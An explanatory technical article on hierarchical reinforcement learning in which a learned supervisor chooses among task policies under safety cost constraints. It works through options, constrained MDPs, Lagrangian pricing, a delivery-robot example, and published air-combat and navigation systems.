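# Hierarchical reinforcement learning with a supervisor that chooses among task policies under safety constraints

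## What the supervisor design is and the concepts it uses

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that divide control of a system between two or more levels of decision-making. In one such arrangement, a learned policy called the supervisor chooses which of several task policies has control. Each task policy is a low-level policy that does one job well. The chosen task policy, rather than the supervisor, operates the system until the job ends or the supervisor withdraws control. Many systems add a safety policy that can take over from whichever task policy is acting. Unsafe events such as collisions are counted separately from the reward for completing tasks, and the designer sets a limit on that count. Papers also use other names for the supervisor, including policy selector, commander, manager and high-level controller.

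Two similar designs are easy to confuse with this one. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level sets subgoals, such as a position to reach, for a single low-level policy, so it does not choose among policies. The selector in *APC-RL* (2026) does choose among low-level policies in every state, but it uses a fixed formula based on estimates of how well each policy would do, and nothing at the upper level is learned. In that paper's tests, the fixed formula gave better stability and performance than a learned upper level.

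### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a basic loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action at each time step, and the environment then produces a new state and a number, the reward. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, speed and sensor readings, and an action might be a command to the wheels. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, or return, on average. Later rewards often count for less, in which case a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

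The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the agent keeps to its policy. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance outcomes. Most learning algorithms use this equation because it lets them correct the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, without waiting for the end of the episode. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The equations require the decision problem to be a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

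### Options and the supervisor's decision problem

A supervisor that chose every wheel command would be no supervisor. It needs a larger unit of choice, and Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied one that the field still uses. Their unit, the option, has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
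- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

One of Sutton and colleagues' examples is an option that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. It can start only where the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Because the initiation set is limited to those places, nobody has to write or train the docking policy for the rest of the building. Sutton and colleagues also allow an option to stop after a set time even if it hasn't reached its goal, and they treat a single action as an option that lasts one step.

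A policy over options does the supervisor's work. It selects an option, the option runs for some number of steps k, and the supervisor then selects again. Since k varies, the supervisor's decisions come at irregular intervals, and its problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues proved that it is always a semi-Markov decision process, a kind of problem in which each choice has a random duration as well as a random outcome. The value of choosing option o in state s becomes

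Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ V(s′) ]

where s′ is now the state in which the option stops. The theorem holds for any Markov decision process and any fixed set of options, so the existing theory of planning and learning carries over to the supervisor.

The theorem covers only the best choice among the available options. In a test with four rooms joined by hallways, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner only options that lead from a room to one of its hallways. The planner found a complete optimal plan in two rounds of calculation when the goal was a hallway, but it could never solve the task with these options when the goal was in the middle of a room. So if every task policy is dangerous in a particular state, a supervisor that can only choose among them has no safe choice there.

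The state alone does not determine what the system will do, because two options may prescribe different actions in the same state. Anyone inspecting the system therefore also has to know which option is in control.

Taken strictly, the framework also requires the supervisor to follow each option until it terminates. Sutton and colleagues relaxed this by comparing the value of continuing the option to the value of choosing again at every step, and interrupting the option when choosing again has the higher value. A takeover by a safety policy is the same kind of interruption, except that danger triggers it instead of a higher expected return.

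### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office, and its supervisor chooses between two task policies at the depot. The corridor policy takes a short route past people and doors, while the detour policy takes a longer, quieter one. Each delivery adds 13 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.15. Collisions are counted separately and do not end the trip. The operator allows up to 0.02 expected collisions per delivery.

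| | Corridor policy | Detour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per delivery | 20 | 40 |
| Return | 13 − 20 × 0.15 = 10 | 13 − 40 × 0.15 = 7 |
| Collision chance per step | 0.2% | 0.0125% |
| Expected collisions per delivery | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Chance of at least one collision | 3.9% | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that collisions at different steps are independent. The penalty of 0.15 per step is part of the reward and does not affect the collision count. The example leaves out discounting, which would favour the corridor further. With γ at 0.99, the 13 earned on the last step would be worth about 10.7 at the depot by the corridor and 8.8 by the detour.

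Halfway along the corridor, ten steps remain, so the value there, which is the expected return from that point on, is 13 − 1.5 = 11.5. The expected number of further collisions is 0.02. This is also a value, computed on collisions instead of reward, and a learned function that estimates it is called a safety critic. Some safety critics estimate the chance of a violation instead of the expected count.

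### Counting harm apart from reward

A supervisor that looks only at reward sends every parcel down the corridor. The designer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but would then have to guess which penalty produces an acceptable collision rate. The alternative is to write the acceptable rate into the problem. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the ordinary kind a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on it:

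maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The limit d is the cost budget. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) set out the general theory, motivated by engineering problems in which one controller must limit delays and losses while keeping throughput high. The controller minimises one cost under inequality constraints on the others. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted this scheme, with reward as the main objective and harm as the constrained quantity.

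When d is 0.02, the corridor policy uses twice the budget and the detour policy uses a quarter of it. A supervisor that must send every parcel the same way has to choose the detour, which reduces its return from 10 points to 7. A supervisor that can split parcels between the two routes can get a higher return than 7 and stay within the budget.

### Averages, tails and hard limits

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. The most popular is the one above, a limit on expected total cost. One reason is that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

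An average is sometimes the wrong quantity to limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative constraints with an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Suppose the car needs 90% of a full charge on half its journeys and 105% on the other half. The average is 97.5%, which is within a 100% limit, but the battery runs out on half the journeys. The driver needs a limit on the total that holds on every journey, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate form of constraint.

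A designer may also limit the probability that anything goes wrong at all. An early paper by Geibel on reinforcement learning under constraints described both forms, a limit on an expected total and a maximum probability that a single run breaks the limit. A recent version of the second form, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires the system to stay inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of at least one unsafe event is never larger than the expected number of them, so a limit of 0.02 expected collisions per trip also caps the chance of a trip with any collision at 2%. But a 2% cap on that chance does not guarantee that the expected number stays within 0.02. If a robot wedges itself against a door once in a thousand trips and bumps it fifty times, its chance of a collision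 on a trip is only 0.1%, but its expected number of collisions is 0.05.

The gap is small for the robot on its two routes because repeat collisions are rare. It is zero where a violation ends the episode, as in the simulated city that Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) used for their tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.

A tail limit restricts the cost of the worst episodes. It is usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines as the expected cost within the worst fraction of outcomes. For example, two policies could both average 0.02 collisions per trip and meet the expected-cost budget, with the first having one collision in every fiftieth trip and the second having twenty in every thousandth. In the worst 0.1% of trips, the first averages 1 collision and the second averages 20. CVaR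 shows this difference only if the fraction is small enough, since both policies average 0.2 collisions over the worst 10% of trips.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 archived training runs on navigation among dense hazards, covering four families of constraint methods. In those runs, safe episodes either had low returns or were too rare to lower the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. A limit on tail cost can therefore be hard to meet while keeping a useful return.

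The strictest form is the hard constraint, a condition that must hold at every step. *SB-TRPO* (2025) defines it as zero cost at all times with probability one, and contrasts this with the positive cost thresholds of most earlier work. Neither of the robot's routes qualifies, because even 0.0125% per step is more than zero. A supervisor with only these two policies could meet a hard constraint only by leaving the parcel at the depot. Testing could easily miss the problem, because a hundred detour trips in a row pass without a collision about 61% of the time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a hard constraint holds, and showing that it does requires an argument about the mechanism. Wachi and colleagues add that constraints that must hold with certainty usually increase safety and reduce reward.

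### Violations during training and violations in use

A supervisor that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns. Suppose the robot's supervisor makes 10,000 practice trips, half by each route, before it settles on the detour. The finished supervisor stays well inside its budget, but the practice trips cause about 225 collisions, 200 of them in the corridor. In a simulator these collisions harm no one, but in a building full of people they would end the project.

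Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define safe reinforcement learning to cover constraints during learning, deployment, or both, so a result can be interpreted only when it is clear which of these it covers. *SB-TRPO* claims safety only for the finished policy and assumes that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. Ascari and colleagues count cumulative violations while the supervisor learns. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that guarantee safety during training usually set a safety limit for each step, while those built on a total-cost budget usually aim for safety after learning has converged. Training on a fixed set of recorded data avoids violations during training because the learner never acts on the real system, but it requires enough data.

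### Where safety can enter

A hierarchy can enforce a constraint at more than one level, the highest being the supervisor's choice of option. The supervisor evaluates the expected harm of a whole option before committing to it, so it can detect dangers that no single action reveals. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green traffic light, which is safe at that moment but leaves too little room to stop when the light turns red. On the robot's trip, the supervisor makes its choice at the depot, between the corridor and the detour.

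Another policy can also take over for safety while an option is running. This may be a recovery policy, which is trained only to return the system to safe states, or a fallback controller, which is usually designed by hand and which engineers trust because they can analyse it. If a crowd gathers when the robot is six steps into the corridor, the choice at the depot can no longer help, but a recovery policy could still back the robot out.

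The lowest place to enforce safety constraints is at or below the task policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) uses learning for high-level decisions and a controller based on a physics model to carry them out. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds the limits into each low-level skill, so that a system that starts inside its safe set stays there. A safety filter, also called a shield, checks a proposed action and can block, replace or reweight it. Filters usually check actions just before they reach the motors, but Ascari and colleagues apply the same idea to whole options.

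The levels affect one another, which makes faults harder to locate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a low-level controller cannot follow commands reliably, the upper level may learn odd behaviour to compensate. It advises testing each low-level skill alone before attributing the fault to the upper level. For example, a robot that always takes the detour may have a cautious supervisor or a badly trained corridor policy, and its routes look the same in both cases. Designers would like to train, change or certify the safety part without having to redo the task part. This property is called separation, and how much of it a system can have depends largely on where its constraint is applied.

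## How the supervisor learns to choose, and in what order the levels are trained

A supervisor learns by trial and error like any other policy, except that it gets feedback once per choice instead of once per time step. At the depot, the delivery robot's supervisor reads the state, which might include the robot's position and the number of people in the corridor. It chooses a task policy, which controls the wheels until the policy ends. The supervisor then credits that choice with all the reward received in the meantime, reads the new state and chooses again. This cycle is usually called call-and-return, including in *Learning Abstract Options* (2018).

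### Updating the value of a choice

When an option has run for k steps and stopped in state s′, the supervisor takes R, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, and corrects its estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum is taken over the options o′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the estimate in each update. This semi-Markov update discounts the value of the next choice by γᵏ, instead of the γ used in the ordinary one-step rule, because the supervisor makes that choice k steps later.

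Suppose γ is 0.99 and the supervisor gets to choose again halfway along the corridor. The first ten steps bring a discounted reward of −1.43, and the value at the halfway point is 10.44. The choice at the depot is worth −1.43 + 0.99¹⁰ × 10.44 = 8.01, the same as one uninterrupted trip of 20 steps. A designer who discounted the halfway value by γ instead of γ¹⁰ would get 8.90. That error grows with the length of the option, so the supervisor would be biased towards slow policies.

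Without discounting, the corridor is worth 10 and the other route 7. If both estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, each corridor trip moves the corridor's estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. After 50 trips by each route, the estimates are 9.95 and 6.96, and a supervisor that picks the higher one sends every parcel down the corridor. That uses twice the collision budget, and more training doesn't help, because the update has no term for collisions.

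The supervisor also has to try both routes before it can use the estimates to compare them. If it always chose the route with the higher estimate and happened to start with the detour, the detour's estimate would rise to 0.7 while the corridor's stayed at zero. The supervisor would then never try the corridor, and would stay within the budget only by accident.

### The AlphaDogfight policy selector

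An early large test of a learned supervisor came from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA had eight teams' programs fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry. It had three task policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone:

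- a control-zone policy, which tries to settle behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent can do little about it;
- an aggressive shooter, which attacks from any side and prefers close shots that do the most damage but leave it open to a counter-move;
- a conservative shooter, which values a shot equally at any distance and avoids enemy fire equally at any distance.

The task policies set the aircraft's controls 50 times per simulated second. The supervisor, which Pope and colleagues call the policy selector, chose again after every fifth action. It received the state without accelerations or the positions of the control surfaces. Because the number of actions per choice, k, was always five, γᵏ was constant, and an ordinary algorithm with one discount per choice was enough. Pope and colleagues set the discount per decision to 0.99 at both levels, so the selector's planning horizon was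 about five times longer in flight time than that of the task policies.

The researchers trained the task policies first, for up to a month each, then froze their weights and trained the selector for up to a week. Freezing the weights kept the policies from changing while the selector learned to choose among them. It also let the researchers reuse policies and add new ones where they saw a gap in skill.

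The selector's reward counted its own hits and the opponent's, with a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent. It also included a penalty for flying low, because dropping below 1,000 feet lost the match. Pope and colleagues added this penalty even though each task policy had already learned to avoid dropping that low, because a risky sequence of switches between policies could still bring the plane down too far. It is unclear from the match records how much the penalty helped. The submitted agent lost none of 300 evaluation matches by flying too low and a version without the penalty lost three, but one later version with the penalty also lost three.

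In 100 matches against the conservative shooter flying alone, the submitted agent won 62 and lost 26. Against the aggressive shooter it won 65 and lost 16. Pope and colleagues also report that the selector's win rate against any opponent was at least as high as that of the best single policy. They print no figures for this, but their results allow one such comparison, against the team's own first hierarchical agent. The submitted agent won 64 matches in 100 against that agent, the aggressive shooter alone won 45, and the conservative shooter alone won 42. They give no figure for the control-zone policy.

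That first hierarchical agent chose between two policies, one of which was the conservative shooter, yet it beat the conservative shooter alone by only 49 to 42. Adding a supervisor evidently did little by itself. The margin grew as the team added a third policy and changed the rewards, the starting positions and the numerical precision, but the records do not show how much each change contributed. Pope and colleagues also picked the submitted version for its record against these same opponents, so that record probably overstates its strength somewhat. At the final event, the submitted version came second overall and beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

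### Commanders for teams of aircraft

Two systems from 2025 extend the idea to teams. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues described the earlier one in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025). They trained a fight policy and an escape policy for each of two aircraft types in a two-dimensional simulator. The fight policy had a five-level curriculum, starting with opponents that hover and ending with opponents controlled by earlier versions of the policy. They then fixed these policies and trained a supervisor, the commander, which tells each aircraft to escape or to attack one of the two nearest opponents. Each choice lasts at most ten steps, but ends sooner if an aircraft goes down, comes near the edge of the map or gets into a good firing position.

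The commander earned +1 for a kill, −1 for a loss and −2 for leaving the map. It also earned a bonus of 0.1 for a sensible choice, such as attacking an opponent that is close and straight ahead. In three-against-three battles, the percentages came out as follows:

| Commander's choices and reward | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the target, with bonus | 63.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| Picks the target, no bonus | 55.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 |
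| Nearest target only, with bonus | 53.5 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nearest target only, no bonus | 48.9 | 21.1 | 30.0 |

The opponents carried the same ammunition and also mixed fighting with fleeing, but in fixed proportions and without a commander. The top row is therefore a fair measure of how much the commander's good choices help. Having more options did not always help, and wins fell to 48.2% when the commander could see and choose among three opponents.

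The policies do not always do what their names suggest, so an inspector cannot tell from a log of the commander's choices what the aircraft did. The escape policy got its team away without a loss in somewhat more than half of encounters with up to three aircraft a side. The fight policy sometimes fled even when its own side clearly outnumbered the opponents, which Selmonaj and colleagues regard as a possible failure. Selmonaj and colleagues also found that the escape policy survived less well when it was rewarded for keeping its distance than when it was trained with penalties alone, because an aircraft could collect enough reward to outweigh the penalty for being shot down. The same problem leads designers to count harm separately from reward.

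*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, October 2025) uses a three-dimensional flight model and three options: defend, engage and attack. Each option runs for at most 15 low-level steps. The commander receives 1 to 5 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind, and −5 for a crash or a loss. These rewards are summed over the time the option runs. The task policies were again trained first, in one-on-one combat against four levels of opponents. The commander needed no curriculum because the task policies had already learned the flying skills.

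The hierarchical system won 90% of three-against-three battles and 83% of ten-against-ten battles, while a single network without a hierarchy won none. The single network also lacked the curriculum and the pre-trained skills, and it faced strong opponents from the start. The comparison therefore shows that the whole training recipe matters, but not how much the commander contributed.

### A navigation supervisor with a continuous range of skills

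Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Adaptive and Explainable Deployment of Navigation Skills via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of policies with a continuous range. A single neural network drives the robot and takes five extra numbers as input. These set how heavily its training reward weighs collisions, progress, speed, smooth turning and distance from obstacles. In the first phase, they drew the five numbers at random for each episode, so the network learned to drive more cautiously or more boldly depending on the numbers. In the second phase, they froze the network and trained a supervisor to output five new numbers at every time step.

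The supervisor's reward was −1 for every step before the robot reached the goal. Collisions carried no separate penalty, so requesting caution improved the supervisor's total reward only where it helped the robot reach the goal. In tests of 100 episodes in each of three unseen simulated buildings, the method performed about as well as the alternatives, except that a single fixed policy, trained for progress and speed with no weight on collisions, did well in the large, busy environments.

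The five numbers make the supervisor's choices easy to interpret. In simulation, the weight on collisions rose near obstacles, and the weight on smooth turning rose in a narrow corridor. For the real-world trial, Lee and colleagues recorded an expert's drive through a shopping mall and checked which numbers the supervisor would have chosen along the way. The trial therefore did not test whether the supervisor could drive the robot there safely.

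### Why joint training is harder

All of these systems use staged training, in which the task policies learn first, followed by the supervisor. None of the teams also trained the same hierarchy jointly, with both levels learning at once, so they argue for staging from theory about what goes wrong in joint training and from problems others have had with it.

Suppose the robot's corridor policy is still learning when the supervisor starts training. At first the policy needs 60 steps to reach the office, so a delivery earns 13 − 9 = 4, which is less than the detour's 7. The supervisor learns to prefer the detour. The corridor policy then gets little practice and may never reach the 20-step trip that would earn 10. If it does improve, the supervisor's estimate of 4 is out of date. Where the option ends can also change, since an early trip may end with the robot stuck at a door and a later one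 at the office.

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, NeurIPS 2024) formalizes this. The supervisor's transition probability from s to s′ is the probability that the chosen low-level policy ends in s′, and the supervisor's reward is the return that policy collects on the way. Both therefore change whenever the low-level policy learns, which is called non-stationarity. Estimates of harm are affected too. If the corridor policy learns to drive faster and hits people more often, a safety critic trained on its earlier trips will underestimate how often it collides with people.

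The supervisor's learning also disturbs the policies below it. *S3* (2026) points out that a low-level policy has to cope with changing assignments from above while it learns to carry them out. A supervisor that picks from a list causes this problem by changing the situations in which it calls each policy. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) includes the option's starting and stopping rules among the parts that disturb one another. It calls separate training a straightforward answer, and also describes a common compromise in which the upper level picks options uniformly at random during a first phase. For the robot, this would give the corridor policy practice until it was worth choosing.

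*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) shows that if the low-level policy has no parameters left to learn, the supervisor's transitions and rewards stay the same throughout training. The argument also applies to a learned policy that has been frozen, but it assumes that nothing else in the environment is learning. In the 2025 air-combat systems, however, the aircraft in a team share a commander that is still learning, so each aircraft's teammates change their behaviour during training even though the flying skills are fixed.

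Joint training is even harder with stored experience, because many algorithms learn from a buffer of past episodes that record what an older low-level policy did. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) examines two well-known corrections, both for supervisors that set subgoals. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) rewrites the record as if the lower level had carried out its instruction ideally. This is valid only if the supervisor's reward does not depend on the path taken. The delivery robot's reward does depend on the path, because the robot loses 0.15 of reward at every step, and so would a reward that counted collisions. The other method, HIRO, replaces the recorded subgoal with one for which the current low-level policy would be likely to take the recorded actions. The supervisor then learns about the substituted subgoal and gets no direct evidence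 about the one it chose.

### A guarantee for learning both levels together

Non-stationarity does not make joint learning hopeless. Yan and Lipton prove that an algorithm can learn both levels together and still approach the best result that the hierarchy allows. They measure progress by regret, the total return lost during training compared with an optimal policy. An episode consists of H_h high-level choices of H_l steps each. After K episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

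Σ [ regret of the subtask's own learner + H_h H_l √N ]

where the sum runs over the distinct subtasks and N is the number of times the learner has visited each one. The losses of the subtasks add up and do not multiply. With a standard learning algorithm in each subtask, total regret grows only as √K, up to logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many episodes therefore cut the average loss per episode to about a tenth.

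The proof depends on controlling where each low-level policy ends. Every high-level choice comes with a goal state, and the low-level learner gets a bonus for finishing there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode can earn at most H_h H_l. The bonus is at least twice that, so a low-level policy can never earn more by missing its goal. The supervisor plans as if every subtask will reach its goal, instead of estimating transitions that keep changing. It also ranks subtasks by an optimistic estimate of their return, which leads it to try subtasks it has little data on.

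The theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions, goals supplied in advance, and, for every subtask, at least one low-level policy that reaches its goal with certainty. Regret is measured against the best hierarchical policy for those goals, so badly chosen goals produce a policy that has low regret but performs poorly. The guarantee covers only return and does not limit collisions during training. A bonus as large as the one in the proof could easily outweigh an ordinary collision penalty in the same reward.

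### Option-critic and how its options collapse

The best-known method for joint training leaves even the division into jobs to the learner. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) derives updates for the policy inside each option and for its termination condition β, and both updates aim at the same total return. The update for the policy makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher return. The update for termination uses the advantage of the option now in control:

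A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected value of letting the supervisor choose afresh. A positive advantage lowers the chance of stopping and a negative one raises it. Halfway along the corridor, for example, carrying on is worth 11.5, while turning back to take the detour needs 50 more steps and is worth 5.5. If the supervisor would pick the corridor nine times in ten, a fresh choice is worth 10.9. The corridor option has an advantage of 0.6 and learns to continue. The detour option, if it were in control there, would have an advantage of −5.4 and learn to stop.

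If the supervisor always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q value. The best option then has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages, so training never lengthens any option, and options tend to shrink to a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out more generally that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so an objective that counts only return gives no incentive to learn long options.

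*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) studies one remedy, a deliberation cost, which acts as a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before replacing it. With a margin of 0.5, the corridor option's advantage of zero counts as 0.5, so the option continues. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the supervisor chooses a duration together with the option and receives a bonus for varied choices. One 20-step corridor run and two 10-step runs earn the same return, apart from discounting, so the bonus spreads the choices over both lengths. Durations did not collapse to one step in that paper's experiments.

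Options can also fail by becoming redundant. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that only the option that currently looks best in a state is updated there, so it improves further, and eventually one option may do the whole task. Its method rewards options for behaving differently and encourages them to stop where the available options differ most, such as in the hallways of the four-room test. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains options to end in predictable places and keeps this goal separate from reward. In its experiments, options with meaningful endings did not collapse onto one policy, even though they were all optimized for the same reward.

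In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) question whether option-critic's options divide the work among themselves. Forcing every option to stop after each step left the benefit of extra options unchanged, so the learned stopping rule had contributed nothing. They concluded that extra options helped by compensating for a lack of exploration within each option. In about three fifths of states, a typical option kept choosing the first action that looked good and stopped learning, a condition they call policy necrosis. Adding options did not improve any single option, but it cut the chance that every option failed in the same state from 59% to 4%. Once Liu and Jing restored exploration, one option solved the task.

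Option-critic does not tie each option to a specific task, which makes the options harder to test for safety. An engineer can test a corridor policy in corridors, but an option that emerged from joint training may perform parts of many tasks. Option-critic also assumes that every option is available in every state, so it does not use initiation sets, the simplest way to prevent a policy from being chosen in states it isn't meant for. The variant Safe Option-Critic adds a safety term to the objective.

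### What freezing gives up

Staged training avoids these failures, but a supervisor over frozen policies can only learn the best way to use them and cannot improve them. Suppose a slower corridor policy could deliver in 24 steps with 0.02 expected collisions. It would earn 9.4 and stay within the budget, while the detour earns only 7. If nobody trained that policy beforehand, training the supervisor will not produce it. Selmonaj and colleagues name reliance on fixed controllers as a limit of the October system, since such controllers may adapt poorly to new or fast-changing situations.

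A frozen policy may also face situations that its training didn't cover. The two shooters in the AlphaDogfight entry trained from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its sights, but the selector could call them at any point in a fight. The October task policies trained in one-on-one combat, observed only the nearest enemy, and then flew in ten-against-ten battles. A safety policy that takes over creates a similar mismatch if the task policy never trained with such interruptions.

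Engineers can raise the limit on the supervisor's performance by adding or retraining a task policy, but the supervisor must then learn again because its estimates for that policy are missing or out of date. In the AlphaDogfight entry, training the supervisor took a week, while training the task policies took a month. Freezing the task policies also keeps measurements of harm usable for longer. Once the robot's policies stop changing, their rates of 0.04 and 0.005 collisions per delivery hold for as long as the building and its traffic stay the same, and a supervisor can use them to plan.

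## Giving the supervisor a safety budget

The Lagrangian method is a common way to keep the supervisor within its collision budget. It subtracts λ points from the supervisor's reward for each collision. Training raises λ while the supervisor is over budget and lowers it while the supervisor is under budget.

### How a price enforces a budget

The Lagrangian combines the expected reward and the limit d on expected cost in one expression:

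L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ ( E[total cost] − d )

where λ cannot be negative. Imagine an opponent who chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy is within budget, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, and L is simply the return. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can keep raising λ and push L down without limit. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that stay within the budget.

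Training approximates this contest in small steps. The supervisor learns from its reward minus the priced cost, so its update becomes

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ R − λC + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where C is the cost that builds up while the option runs, discounted in the same way as R. After each batch of episodes, the price moves in proportion to the overspend, with η setting the size of the move:

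λ ← max( 0, λ + η [ average cost − d ] )

For the delivery robot, the corridor is worth 10 − 0.04λ and the detour 7 − 0.005λ:

| Price per collision | Corridor | Detour | Supervisor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Corridor |
| 50 | 8 | 6.75 | Corridor |
| 85.7 | 6.57 | 6.57 | Either |
| 120 | 5.2 | 6.4 | Detour |

The two routes tie when the penalty for the corridor's 0.035 extra collisions equals its 3 extra points, which happens at 3/0.035, or about 85.7 points per collision. The supervisor can mix the routes without reducing its return after the penalty only at this value. If it takes the corridor with probability p, it expects 0.04p + 0.005(1 − p) collisions, which equals 0.02 when p is 3/7. On average, three deliveries in seven then earn 10 and the other four earn 7, so the average return is about 8.29.

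The penalty also shows that no other mix does better. With a penalty of 85.7 points per collision, neither route scores more than 6.57, so no mix of them does either. A policy within the budget loses at most 0.02 × 85.7 = 1.71 points to the penalty, so its return before that deduction is at most 6.57 + 1.71, which is again 8.29 apart from rounding. The penalty is also the rate at which return increases with the budget, so raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.021 would add about 0.086 points per delivery.

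### A limit on the average and a limit on each choice

The 3-in-7 policy averages 0.02 collisions per delivery, but no single delivery has that rate, and about 86% of all collisions happen in the corridor. The operator could apply the cap of 0.02 to each choice separately. Under this stricter rule the corridor never qualifies, so every parcel takes the detour and the return is 7 per delivery, 1.29 points lower than under the 3-in-7 policy.

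The right rule depends on the purpose of the limit. If 0.02 comes from the company's yearly repair budget, only the total matters, and a limit on the average allows more reward. If 0.02 is the most risk that the operator will accept on any one delivery, the 3-in-7 policy breaks the limit on three deliveries in seven. A limit on each choice is also easier to check, because an engineer can test each option alone, whereas the average depends on how often the supervisor picks each option. However, a limit on each choice does not keep the total for a longer trip under 0.02. A robot that makes five choices can reach 0.1 expected collisions even if each choice stays within the limit.

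### Why the price oscillates

The best policy mixes the two routes, but a supervisor that always picks the option with the higher score uses only one route in each round. Suppose the operator measures the collision rate exactly and sets η to 100. A round of deliveries by the corridor is 0.02 over budget and raises the collision penalty by 2. A round by the detour is 0.015 under budget and lowers the penalty by 1.5. Starting from a penalty of zero, the supervisor uses the corridor for 43 rounds, until the penalty reaches 86 and it switches to the detour. After that, the penalty moves between 84.5 and 87.5, and the supervisor repeats a seven-round cycle with three rounds by the corridor and four by the detour.

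Averaged over the cycle, this is exactly the best policy. But when the operator stops training, the current supervisor sends every parcel the same way, and in three of the seven rounds that supervisor uses twice the budget. The operator could instead save the supervisors from all seven rounds and pick one at random for each delivery.

Real training oscillates more widely because the supervisor reacts late. Its estimates reflect old collision penalties, and the penalty keeps moving in the same direction while they catch up. Because collisions are rare, their measured rate is also noisy. A batch of 100 corridor deliveries has four collisions on average, against a budget of two, but about one batch in eleven has at most one, which lowers the penalty when it should rise. A smaller η reduces both effects but keeps the supervisor over budget for longer at the start. With η at 10, the supervisor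 would spend 429 rounds in the corridor before its first detour.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, blame the instability on a circular dependency in which the cost estimate depends on the policy and the policy is trained against that estimate. The method is still a common baseline, and Ascari and colleagues compared their option shield with it.

### A penalty on variability, with no budget

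A designer can stop the price from oscillating by fixing the weight in advance, but then nothing ties the weight to a budget. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, took this approach, and they penalised unpredictable outcomes instead of counted harm. Their measure uses the temporal-difference error δ, which is the gap between new evidence and the old estimate that drives a learning update. Once the estimates have settled, this error averages zero, so the average of its square is its variance. The objective is

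maximise Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[ δ² ]

where s₀ and o₀ are the first state and option of an episode, and ψ is the fixed weight.

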